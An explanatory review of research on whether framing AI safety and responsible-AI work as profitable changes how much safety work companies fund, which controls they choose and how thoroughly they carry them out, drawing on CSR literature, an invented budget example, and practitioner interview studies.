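# Does selling safety as a business benefit change what safety work gets done?

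## What does selling safety as a business benefit mean, and what could it change?

AI safety work consists of the measures, or controls, a company uses to keep its AI systems from causing harm. Examples include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who may copy a model, tests before release, and reviews that can delay a launch. Controls cost money and take time, and the people who want them usually have to persuade someone with a budget. One way to do that is to make a business case, which means arguing that a control is worth adopting because it benefits the company.

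The practice is older than AI. Tonello (2011), in *The Business Case for Corporate Social Responsibility*, reports that management scholars have been looking for a business case for good corporate behaviour since the 1960s. They did so partly to answer the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a corporation should pursue only its shareholders' economic interests. If good works were profitable, his objection would lose much of its force. Tonello lists four usual promises: lower costs and risks, an advantage over competitors, a better reputation, and "win-win" outcomes that serve several groups at once. He also distinguishes a narrow business case, which accepts a measure only if it is clearly linked to financial performance, from a broad one that counts indirect benefits too. The broad version can justify more measures but is harder to check.

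Advocates make companies similar promises about responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and safety in AI products. They say this work makes operations more efficient, protects a company's reputation, earns customers' trust and lowers legal risk. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that practitioners frequently cite regulatory risk to win internal support for their work.

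### Putting a number on it

Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, turned these promises into an equation. The group, from the University of Notre Dame and IBM, distinguishes three kinds of return. Economic return is money: new revenue, avoided costs, easier access to capital. Reputational return is trust, loyalty or staff morale, which may turn into money later. The third kind is capability. Here they borrow the idea of a "real option" from finance, a small investment now that gives a company the ability to do something useful later, such as reusing a compliance tool to test other software. In simplified form:

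ROI = (E + R + C − I) / I

E, R and C are the economic, reputational and capability returns, discounted to today's money, and I is everything the company invested.

In their example, a company with revenues of $100 million considers a $1 million platform for managing AI risks. Under the draft of the EU's AI Act that they used, a fine could reach 6% of revenue, or $6 million. Avoiding that fine is worth $5.4 million after a 10% discount because it would fall a year later, which gives a return of 440%. Favourable press coverage worth $0.45 million in today's money raises the return to 485%. The managers then notice that spending another $0.3 million would let them use the platform to cut software testing costs, saving $0.45 million in today's money. The extra spending leaves the company $0.15 million better off, but the return falls to 385% because the investment is larger.

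The authors call the example a toy. It treats the fine as certain unless the company buys the platform. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, the expected saving would be $0.54 million and the platform would lose money on economic return alone; it breaks even at a chance of about 19%. The result depends just as much on the size of the fine. IBM later cited a real case of the costs of neglect, in which a Berlin bank paid €300,000 for rejecting a credit application by algorithm without the transparency that EU data protection law requires. Avoiding a fine of that size would not come close to paying for the platform.

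The equation also omits external harm, meaning harm that falls on people other than the company and its customers and so does not show up in its profits. E, R and C are all returns to the company, so harm to other people counts only if a shareholder, government, employee or customer makes it affect those returns.

Bevilacqua and colleagues concede that they had no data to support their framework. Several of them later collected some in a survey of 915 executives for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* (October 2025). Companies in the top quarter for ethics spending, as a share of their AI spending, attributed 30% more operating profit to AI than the bottom quarter did, averaged over two years. This correlation relies on executives' reports about their own firms, and IBM sells AI governance software and advice. IBM thinks the link most likely reflects how mature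 a firm's use of AI is. If so, well-run firms both spend more on ethics and earn more from AI, and the spending need not cause the earnings.

### Amount, mix and thoroughness

If the business case persuades a company, it could change how much money, staff time and computing power the company puts into safety work. It could also change which controls the company chooses and how thoroughly staff carry out each one. For example, it could affect whether testers get three weeks with a new model or two days, and whether a bad result stops the release.

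The amount a company spends on safety, the work it chooses, and the quality of that work can change in opposite directions. A company persuaded by the business case may double its safety budget but spend all of the new money on features its customers can see. Another may adopt a demanding test and then run it carelessly. So a study that reports only spending, or only adoption, leaves most of the question unanswered.

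The argument that safety is good for business can also get credit for changes that an incentive caused. If hospitals refuse to buy software without privacy controls, a company that wants hospitals as customers will build those controls whether or not anyone inside it argues that they earn trust. The argument adds something to the incentive only if managers did not know about the hospitals' refusal, underrated it, or needed a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make much the same distinction in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. One can change what a company expects to gain by changing the world, for instance by rewarding responsible development, or by giving the company evidence about the world as it already is.

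Separating the effect of framing from the effect of incentives takes care. An experiment can isolate framing, the choice of reasons used to present a proposal, by showing managers the same proposal justified by profit, morality or law. Comparing firms whose customers demand a certificate with firms whose customers don't measures the effect of the incentive together with that of any arguments people made along the way. Ordinary business experience rarely isolates either effect. Fidelity Investments, one of IBM's case studies, reduced internal resistance to AI reviews by presenting them as integral to the success of AI projects, but it streamlined the review process at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much each change contributed.

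The business argument may also do harm where it adds no safety work. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, interviewed 34 managers and found two ways of explaining spending on AI governance, one based on values and the other on financial gain or avoided cost. The financial explanation tended towards concrete, measurable results, but the interviewers warn that it can narrow attention to the short term and seem insincere. The explanation based on values often came without a clear set of actions. Interviews about how managers make sense of their investments cannot show which explanation caused more investment. They do suggest that the business argument could backfire, because a company that would have paid for a control on principle might drop it after learning to ask what it earns. Askell and colleagues, whose method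 assumes for simplicity that companies care only about profit, similarly caution that "treating companies as profit-driven entities can be self-fulfilling".

### Five controls and a budget

The effect on the mix of safety work is the easiest to overlook. In an invented example, an AI company has a safety budget of 100 and five controls to choose from, with all figures in the same unit of money. One control protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies them has the model. Another is dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could do things like help somebody build a weapon.

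| Control | Cost | Benefit to the company | External harm avoided | Company's benefit per unit of cost | Total benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 40 | 120 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| Procurement certificate | 30 | 75 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Privacy controls | 30 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 3.33 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 50 | 25 | 200 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 50 | 10 | 250 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

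A manager who ranks the controls by the company's own return buys the filter, the certificate and the privacy controls. Together they cost 100, bring the company 255 and avoid 75 of external harm. A manager who ranks them by total benefit, to the company and everyone else, buys weight protection and capability testing instead. These also cost 100, but they bring the company only 35 and avoid 450 of external harm.

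A bigger budget would not change which safety work gets funded. If the manager had 200, the second 100 would go unspent or to something other than safety, because weight protection and capability testing each cost 50 and return only 25 and 10. A better presentation would not help either, provided it was honest, because it would have to show that capability testing loses the company 40.

Making the company bear some of the external harm does help. If it bore 20%, through liability for instance, weight protection would be worth 65 to it (25 plus 40) and capability testing 60 (10 plus 50). Each costs 50, so both would be worth buying. But with a budget of 100, the company would still choose the filter, the certificate and the privacy controls first, so it would also need a bigger budget to fund the other two. If the budget stayed at 100, the company would have to bear roughly half of the external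 harm before capability testing displaced any of those three.

Ranking by profit does damage in this example because the numbers mostly pair high profit with little protection for outsiders. The privacy controls are an exception, with a decent return to the company and a decent benefit to everyone else. If most real controls are like them, ranking by profit would do little damage. Finding out how many are would require data on real controls.

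### When responsible development pays

There are theoretical reasons to expect a gap, though. Askell and colleagues first describe when private and public interests would align. Buyers would know how safe a product is, or learn from its failures, and would pay less for dangerous products. Failures would damage the maker's reputation and lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expected to deal with the same customers and regulators for years would then have good financial reasons to invest in safety. Where buyers lack information, liability law and safety regulation can partly compensate.

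They judged these incentives to be weaker in AI than in other industries. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and developers themselves may be unable to predict how a model will fail. Much of the harm also falls on third parties. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the accused, but the court that bought it may not notice. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company. Others could exceed what a company is able to pay, and because bankruptcy limits its losses, the company has reason to give too little weight to catastrophes. This matters most for controls like weight protection and capability testing, which are valuable largely because they prevent rare and very large harms. AI-specific regulation barely existed when they wrote, but it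 has grown since, which is partly why practitioners can now appeal to it.

Competition can weaken the incentives further. Safety work takes time, and delay hurts a company if the first to market gains more than the second. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to do worse, so they have reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and treat it as a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them be careful, yet each expects to do better by cutting corners. They suggest that the drug industry, where speed is also profitable, mostly avoids such a race because regulation, liability and market forces make firms bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

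In their model a company develops responsibly if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. The payoff is a if both are careful, b if only this company is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. Five things therefore favour care: trust that the rival will reciprocate (a higher p), a large shared gain (a), a small loss from being careful alone (b), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (c), and a bad outcome when everyone cuts corners (d). Customers who pay more for safety raise a and b. Liability lowers c and d. A business case changes none of these payoffs, but it can correct a manager who has misjudged them, and promoting accurate beliefs is in fact the first remedy the authors propose.

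All of this depends on at least a moderate advantage to moving first. Askell and colleagues say there may not be one, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Adopting a control in name only

The invented table also assumes that a company fully carries out every control it pays for. The company earns its 75 from the procurement certificate when buyers see it, and would earn the same 75 if its staff skipped half of the procedures behind it and nobody found out. Researchers call adoption substantive when an organisation adopts a policy and changes its daily practice to match, and symbolic when it adopts the policy in name and carries on much as before. They call the gap between formal policy and actual practice decoupling.

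The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Societies develop shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Having these things, whether or not they work, makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings it loans, customers and protection against charges of negligence. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a building's managers need No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid such charges. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources conflict, so an organisation that enforced all of them would get less done. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure, let the actual work differ from it, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

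Meyer and Rowan did not consider decoupling fraud, since people inside such organisations often act in good faith and work hard to make things run. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall, but they expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders find the output hard to evaluate. AI safety fits that description well, because according to Askell and colleagues, buyers, regulators and even developers can measure little of it. In IBM's survey, 43% of executives reported stated AI ethics principles, while 30% reported impact assessments and 26% reported ethics specialists embedded in the business. This is only a weak hint of decoupling, because companies may write their principles first and build the rest later.

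*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews later research on when organisations decouple. Managers at Swedish Rail expected a radical reform to cause near chaos, but it hardly affected rail traffic. Among American companies that adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives, late adopters, who were responding to outside pressure, were less likely to put the plans into effect than early adopters, who had efficiency reasons of their own. This matters for a business case built on what customers or investors expect, because such a case attracts companies that, like the late adopters, are responding to outside pressure. Whether organisations put into effect what they adopt is also a question for management system standards, which govern how an organisation runs its processes, with outside auditors certifying compliance, and for frontier safety frameworks,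 the policies in which AI labs publish how they test their most capable models for severe risks. Critics of the labs use a harsher term, safetywashing, for presenting work as safety work when it does little to reduce risk.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson also report less decoupling between policy and practice where powerful people inside a company care about the practice, and where the company depends on outsiders who value it or can monitor it. Customers give a company a business reason for safety whether they ask to see a certificate or the test results, but a company that skips the tests risks losing business only from those who ask for the results.

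## Does a business argument win more support from managers than a moral one?

Management scholars use the term "issue selling" for the ways employees below the top of a company get senior managers to notice an issue and act on it. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed the idea in 1993. An engineer who asks for two more weeks to test a model is selling an issue, and she has to decide early on whether to talk about money.

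Most people in business think that someone seeking a manager's support should make a business argument. *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) describes an experiment by Scott Sonenshein, who had MBA students choose a social issue they cared about and write down privately why it mattered to them. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student wrote a memo trying to interest a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company in the issue. The memos gave more economic reasons than the private notes did, and fewer reasons based on values. The shift towards economic reasons was larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility.

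That experiment measured what people think will persuade. Nobody answered the memos.

### Recalled pitches and written scenarios

Sonenshein and Ashford later helped to test the belief in *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which reports three surveys of people at work and one experiment with written scenarios. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled speaking to a superior about a social issue, such as local charity, disaster relief, or gender and race at work. Moral language was much more strongly associated with success when the argument fitted the organisation's values.

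The other survey covered 176 people, both employees and the managers they had tried to convince. Employees reported how much moral and business language they had used, and managers reported how well the pitch had worked, so employees did not rate their own success. Again, moral language tended to succeed when the issue related to the company's mission and faltered when the issue did not. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill.

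Economic language had little effect in either direction. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016), a talk on an earlier, five-study version of the research, reported no effect for the business case and a positive relationship for the moral case in some of the studies. Moral language combined with a good fit with the mission did best, but the advantage was modest. The vertical axis of Mayer's chart runs only from 5 to 6, so the best and worst combinations differ by at most about one point.

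Mayer and colleagues also tested whether moral language works by strengthening managers' wish to help others or by making them expect to feel guilty if they refused. The evidence favoured guilt. This could affect which measures get approved, because a manager can relieve guilt by approving something visible and cheap. The studies did not compare the quality of the measures that managers backed.

Sonenshein's earlier experiment gives a reason to distrust the surveys. If employees save economic arguments for their least sympathetic bosses, those arguments will succeed less often even if they are just as persuasive. Suppose either kind of argument wins over 60% of sympathetic managers and 20% of unsympathetic ones. Employees make 100 moral pitches, 80 of them to sympathetic managers, and 100 economic pitches, 80 of them to unsympathetic managers. The moral pitches succeed 52% of the time and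 the economic ones 28%, even though the choice of argument made no difference. The scenario experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who read which argument, but the managers gave up nothing by agreeing to an imaginary request.

"Fit" is also not a purely moral idea. When a water utility campaigns for clean water, it does right, but it also uses its expertise and improves its reputation, and its managers know this without being told. The result is therefore compatible with managers having cared about the business benefit all along. Either way, the practical advice is much the same. An employee of an AI developer whose published mission mentions safety should point to that mission and need not lead with the financial benefit.

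### Different managers, different arguments

Listeners vary a good deal in how they respond to each argument. Mayer's talk also covered three studies of company diversity statements and managers' hiring decisions. Overall, the business case had no direct effect on hiring to increase diversity, while the moral case sometimes had a positive effect. But the business case worked better with white men, and the moral case worked better with women and members of racial minorities. In a company whose budget holders are mostly white men, the conventional advice may be right for diversity.

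*Happy Talk*, a manuscript on diversity rhetoric written for the Academy of Management Journal, cites further evidence on that side. In earlier experiments, messages stressing the value of diversity often reduced discrimination and increased employees' support for diversity programmes. The value in such messages need not be financial, so they are only a rough match for a business case. But the results count against a general rule that useful consequences make a poor argument.

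Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger ran four studies on what executives already believe about social responsibility and profit, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review and IESE Business School's *Social responsibility* (2017). In one, 47 executives played a game in which they predicted a company's financial performance from information about its social performance. Those who held what the researchers call fair market ideology, an idealised view of the market economy as fair and legitimate, were more likely to expect good behaviour and profit to go together. Two further studies found that the ideology caused this belief. The researchers then asked 105 managers and executives how willing they were to invest in corporate social responsibility (CSR). Those with the ideology believed the business case more strongly than the others but were no more willing to invest, because they also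 felt less moral outrage at the problems the investments were meant to address.

Stanford Social Innovation Review concludes that trying to convince company leaders that such programmes pay "may therefore be a waste of time". That goes further than the findings. Waeger's explanation is that the two effects cancel out, which they can only do if believing the business case raises willingness to invest. The better reason for pessimism is that many executives already believe the business case, so they would learn nothing new from hearing it.

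Some managers may not respond to either a business argument or a moral one. A research summary from Georgia Tech compares describing social programme investments in dollars with describing them in other units, such as trees planted or meals served. Managers who did not personally support such programmes invested the same amount either way.

### When an appeal to money backfires

A business argument could reduce managers' support for safety work, not just fail to increase it. Research on saving energy suggests that mentioning money can sometimes reduce support, although those experiments tested consumers, not managers.

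Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, asked drivers to check their tyre pressure, which saves fuel and so reduces both costs and emissions. The researchers expected people to prefer seeing themselves as green rather than greedy. In a questionnaire, 98 Dutch drivers imagined following a sign at an air pump. Those who read the environmental version expected to feel slightly better about it than those who read the financial one (5.66 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups found their sign about equally credible. In the same questionnaire, drivers rated a 1.5% cut in fuel costs as slightly more worthwhile than a 1.5% cut in emissions, so they valued the money but appeared not to enjoy acting for its sake.

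The researchers then put signs beside the pumps at a petrol station in Blacksburg, Virginia, for four hours a day on 22 days. Each sign offered coupons for a free tyre check, and the team rotated four versions.

| Appeal on the sign | Coupons taken | Estimated share of customers noticing the sign who took one |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | 8.7% |
| None (plain offer) | 7 | 5.5% |
| Personal safety | 5 | 4.0% |
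| Money | 0 | 0% |

The financial sign did significantly worse than both the environmental sign and the plain offer. The environmental sign did not do significantly better than the plain offer, so the result supports avoiding the money argument more than it supports adding a moral one. However, the evidence is limited to 23 coupons at one petrol station, and the financial sign's picture of burning dollar bills may itself have put people off.

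*Advertising energy saving programs* (Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger test, in which 1,172 American adults saw an advertisement for an electricity-saving programme that stressed lower bills, a lower environmental impact, or both. On a scale from 1 to 8, average willingness to enrol was 6.16 for the environmental version, 5.74 for the financial version and 5.89 for the combined one. The gap between the first two is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

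The combined version did worse than the environmental one, even though it offered a second real benefit, so giving every reason at once may not be the safe choice. People's explanations of their answers suggest why. About 42% mentioned money whichever advertisement they had seen, but the share who mentioned the environment was 24% after the environmental version, 17% after the combined one and 12% after the financial one. People thought about their bills without prompting, and reminding them of the savings seems to have displaced their environmental reason. Self-described conservatives, a smaller group, responded much the same to all three versions.

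Schwartz and colleagues had no truly neutral advertisement, so their main experiment cannot show whether mentioning money lowered people's willingness or mentioning the environment raised it. The plain offer at the petrol station provides some evidence that mentioning money can put people off, but that evidence comes from only those few coupons. Schwartz and colleagues also cite a Swiss case in which support for a nearby nuclear waste store fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when researchers offered residents compensation. Because that offer changed the incentive itself, the case is little help in predicting what happens when someone merely points out an existing benefit.

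These results may not apply to managers. A driver who takes a coupon to save a few dollars may feel petty, but a manager who saves the company money is doing the job and has little reason to feel ashamed. Bolderdijk and colleagues also expect economic appeals to work better when the benefit is large, obvious once explained, and new to the listener, as with home insulation. A business case that tells managers about a customer requirement they had missed would fit that description, unlike a general claim that safety builds trust.

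A business case can also affect people it wasn't meant to persuade. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why the business case for diversity can backfire*, about 80% of Fortune 500 companies justify diversity by its benefits to the business, while 5% justify it as a matter of fairness. In *The business case for diversity backfires* (2023), Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan had members of underrepresented groups read one of these justifications from a prospective employer. Gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender professionals, women seeking technical jobs and African American students expected to belong less at the company after reading the business case than after the fairness case. One of the researchers told Time that stating a commitment to diversity without justifying it worked best.

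Georgeac and Rattan tested the explanation that readers felt threatened as members of a group, and that threat has no obvious counterpart in an argument for testing a model. But AI companies recruit people who care about safety for its own sake, and those people read the company's reasons too. A business case might put them off whether or not it wins over their managers.

### Does the business case narrow what managers consider?

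All of these experiments offered people one proposal and measured how much they liked it. A business case might also change which proposals managers think of, and so change the mix of safety work. *Cognitive frames in corporate sustainability* (Hahn, Pinkse and colleagues, 2014) sets out a theory of how this could happen. A frame here is a mental filter that a manager brings to a situation, so it lasts longer than the wording of a single pitch. The paper contrasts a business case frame, in which environmental and social goals count to the extent that they serve financial ones, with a paradoxical frame, in which all the goals count and a manager accepts that they sometimes conflict.

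The theory divides how managers handle an issue into scanning for information, interpreting it, and responding. Managers with a business case frame look mainly for information that bears on financial results. They tend to see an issue as clearly good or bad for the company and to feel in control of it, and they favour practical responses close to what the company already does. Managers with a paradoxical frame notice more, feel more ambivalent, and consider broader responses. But seeing so many conflicts may also make them cautious, so they are not reliably better at getting things done.

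The theory predicts that dangerous-capability testing might be left off the list of options in the invented budget of five controls, which is worse than being ranked low. A manager with a business case frame might never ask how much harm the testing would prevent, because the answer isn't part of the calculation.

Tests of the theory have mostly been indirect. For example, Schulte and Paris (2024), in *Working the system*, surveyed 554 managers of small and medium-sized firms in the United Arab Emirates about their habits of thought, including paradoxical thinking, and their firms' sustainability practices. A survey like this can show whether the two are correlated, but it cannot show that a frame caused a manager to overlook an option, because firms with ambitious programmes may also teach their managers to notice conflicts. It also does not show that hearing a business case gives a manager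 a business case frame, since a manager may talk about profit in a budget meeting and think differently outside it.

Researchers could compare business and moral arguments directly, at little cost, by giving managers the same risk and budget, varying only the reasons for acting, and asking them to propose controls before choosing among them. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI safety or AI ethics, nor even a simpler one that compares a profit argument with a moral argument for a single AI control. The evidence from inside AI companies comes from interviews with staff, who can describe which arguments they used but cannot show how managers would have responded to different ones.

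### From agreement to action

Most of this research does not measure what happens after people agree. Mayer and colleagues measured how successful a pitch was, Hafenbrädl and Waeger measured willingness to invest, and Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether they would enrol but did not check whether anyone did. The petrol station experiment recorded real behaviour, but the researchers counted coupons rather than tyre checks. These studies therefore provide evidence about whether a manager approves a control, but almost none about how thoroughly staff carry it out.

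Lee and Hageman's experiment in *Talk the Talk or Walk the Walk?* had managers choose between biodegradable production and short-term profit. Managers chose more biodegradable production, and accepted less profit, when environmental performance was an explicit part of their evaluation than when it was only implied. They were responding to how the company would judge them, an incentive that an engineer arguing for a longer test period can rarely change by choosing better words.

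## Which responsible-AI work gets funded when staff argue from profit?

Researchers have asked many AI practitioners how they win support for responsible AI, but have seldom checked what that support produced. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Wesley Hanwen Deng and colleagues, covers 161 empirical studies of people working in industry, the latest from August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they have inside knowledge of the subject but also a stake in it.

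More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff and work to deadlines set by product teams. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. These problems are worse at startups, because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team. Deng and colleagues found four suggestions in the literature for getting companies to do more: making the work easier, promising long-term profit and a better reputation, citing demand from customers and users, and citing regulation.

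Many practitioners said that promising long-term profit was one of their main ways of persuading leaders. But practitioners also told researchers that this argument was more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. If they are right, the business case affects how thoroughly companies do the work as well as how much of it they approve. The evidence is thin, because Deng and colleagues attribute the view to practitioners in "many studies" without citing any for it, and the view rests on impressions of motives, not on measurements of the work's quality.

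The same review suggests another explanation for shallow work. Practitioners said that they only had time for superficial checks for bias, and that a lack of resources was turning their reviews into box-ticking. A team given two weeks and one engineer would do shallow work whether it won them with a profit argument or a moral one. Employees may also save the profit argument for their least willing leaders, as Sonenshein's memo experiment suggests, and those leaders would probably have done the least whatever the argument.

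### Promised profit and visible demand

Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways to motivate managers, telling them that responsible AI builds trust in the long run and showing them a customer who is asking for it. In several studies, teams became more willing to invest once the businesses or people using their products showed concrete interest. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, report that work on explainability (making it possible to see why a model gave the answer it did) gained support inside companies when customers' demand for more transparent systems became visible.

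Customer demand is an incentive in itself, but the word "visible" suggests it also mattered whether managers knew about the demand. The interviews can't show how much of the new support came from the demand and how much from somebody pointing it out.

Customer demand also affects what a company builds. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model needs explanations that its staff and its regulator can use, but these may be little help to the applicants it turns down.

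When no customer has asked for safety work, an employee has to prove that harm will cost the company money, which is hard. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of them, called James in the paper, had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some features down to make them safer, but it had to find evidence that the platform was linked to real-world harm and that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them down. James didn't think he saw any such evidence while he was there. The company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it, and without it the company kept favouring engagement.

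Nobody at James's company seems to have had to prove that more engagement would not cause expensive harm. Where managers put the burden of proof on the safety side, the business case for a safety measure fails whenever staff lack the numbers to support it, even if the measure would have paid for itself.

### Fear of bad press

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 practitioners from 13 companies what had made their companies take responsible-AI work more seriously. The interviews took place between July and September 2023. Ten of the interviewees were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Their employers had from fewer than 100 to more than 50,000 staff and worked in finance, healthcare, entertainment, hiring and other industries. The researchers were looking for past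 successes, so the interviews provide more evidence about arguments that worked than about arguments that failed. Two of the three researchers work for a company in the responsible-AI business.

Every participant mentioned fear of bad press. Six stressed the value of keeping a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one said that citing these failures was the most effective thing they had done. Good press was a much weaker motive. The only notable exception was a public ethics award, which one organisation then wanted to live up to. Nearly everyone also mentioned legal compliance. Some companies feared even a weak lawsuit, because the other side might obtain embarrassing internal documents.

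The business case that practitioners found persuasive was mostly about avoiding losses. An interviewee in *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". A company that wants to avoid scandal has good reason to fix problems a journalist is likely to notice, but less reason to fix harms that are hard to see or trace back to the company.

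Fear of publicity can also reduce safety work. One of Wang and colleagues' participants, who worked at a social media company, said the company was working on responsible AI but was too scared to discuss the work or implement anything visible, in case critics found it inadequate. Such a company could still run a fairness test that outsiders wouldn't hear about, but it probably wouldn't give users a notice about a model's weaknesses.

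Seven participants said that their companies wanted to look better than competitors, especially those that had mistreated or got rid of their responsible-AI teams. One added that a company can more easily compete with richer rivals on responsibility than on generative AI. But a participant at a large entertainment company pointed out that nobody had defined responsibility for advanced AI and "no one agrees on what's enough", so a company didn't have to do much to demonstrate it. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a gap between policy and practice here, because outsiders cannot evaluate the output.

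Responsible-AI budgets also followed the economy. Several participants said they had more resources in good times, and three said a recent downturn had led to hiring pauses. These cuts hint that managers saw the work as a luxury, since they might have protected it if they believed it saved money. The evidence is weak, though, because companies short of cash also postpone investments they expect to pay off.

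### Which topics gain support

One of Wang and colleagues' participants, at a manufacturer with more than 50,000 employees, gave the most direct account of how support differs by topic. Privacy assessments and bias tests got "great traction" there, while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were harder to promote. This is one person's account of one company, and the explanation offered was that people already knew about privacy and fairness, with no suggestion that these topics were more profitable.

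Surveys support part of this account. Deng and colleagues found four papers that compared how practitioners rank responsible-AI topics. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers connect to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But two of the papers put fairness and transparency near the top, while the other two put them below reliability, safety and accountability. The surveys asked what practitioners considered important, which may differ from what their companies paid for.

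Support for responsible-AI work depends heavily on who wants it. Transparency, for example, lagged at the manufacturer but gained support elsewhere once customers wanted it. Staff can point to laws when they argue for privacy work, and to embarrassing headlines when they argue for work on bias. The business case for addressing AI's effects on workers is weaker, because the people who lose their jobs to a system are rarely the ones who buy it.

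Arguing from profit may win funding for only some of the work on even a popular topic such as fairness. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) quotes a LinkedIn engineer who argued that fairness is good business because a biased product might appeal to only one population, which would limit user growth. This is a sensible reason for a company to treat potential users fairly, but it gives the company no reason to be fair to people who will never be users, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a biased tool.

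The work companies support may also differ from what the public wants. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2022 survey led by Maurice Jakesch found that a representative sample of Americans gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. Two of those three had lagged at the manufacturer.

A business argument can also change the purpose of a control after a team has agreed to it. The participant from the manufacturer described persuading a team that wanted to collect as much data as possible. The argument was that a more transparent system would get people to talk more and so give the team more data. A team that accepts transparency for that reason may judge the feature by how much data it brings in, and drop it if users become more guarded. The same argument could also work against privacy, because it treats collecting more data as a benefit.

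### Selling a better product

Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no power to require changes. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to find allies and persuade colleagues one team at a time. One of them, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because those terms were loaded. Instead, Kate offered to help the teams make a better product, which everyone could support.

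A business argument sometimes corrects a mistaken belief. Product teams often assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, often heard this worry but did not find that his suggestions made models worse in practice. Correcting that belief is the clearest example in these interviews of what a business argument could add to the profit incentive.

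Arguing from profit didn't remove the other obstacles. Teams resisted recommendations that would delay a launch, and the company judged employees by measures such as revenue and user numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on; James had three bosses in three months. Some problems also couldn't be presented as ways to improve a product. Several interviewees gave examples of features where the right solution was not to use AI.

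Metcalf and colleagues found that advocates, too, often restricted their own efforts to what they thought the market would allow. They interviewed 17 people, nearly all responsible for ethics in some form, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Hahn and colleagues predict that a business case frame narrows what managers consider, but here the narrowing could happen before a manager had seen any proposal. Researchers who count rejected proposals would miss the measures that advocates never proposed.

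Controls that can stop something are the most likely to suffer. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people won't use a system that is a roadblock and adds no value, because they don't have to. The participant from the manufacturer described their own team to Wang and colleagues in similar terms: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel."

The participant at the social media company described a compromise in which their team would persuade a product team to delay a release by an agreed number of weeks and show that it was working on the problem during that time. Product teams liked knowing when the delay would end. But Wang and colleagues note that such agreements are hard to enforce, and that effort is not enough for the users affected by the result. This kind of review changes how long a company works on a problem before release, but doesn't require the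 company to solve it first.

The same participant also said that fixes to a model's output are easier to introduce widely than changes to how it learns, because they require less coordination between teams. An output filter therefore has an advantage even when changing the training would reduce more harm.

### Choosing only what pays

If profit decides which responsible-AI practices a company adopts, we would expect it to adopt only the profitable ones. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, studied committees modelled on the boards that review research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues cite this study for cases in which companies adopted ethical practices only where these matched business incentives, and add that review boards are still relatively rare and often lack clear authority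 or resources. Such a board may be unable to delay a profitable product.

*Doing versus saying* (Bughin, 2024) found, in a survey of more than 1,000 top executives in the United States and Europe, that only a small minority of large firms had put responsible AI into practice extensively. Competitive pressure was associated with carrying out policies rather than designing them, and social pressure with the reverse.

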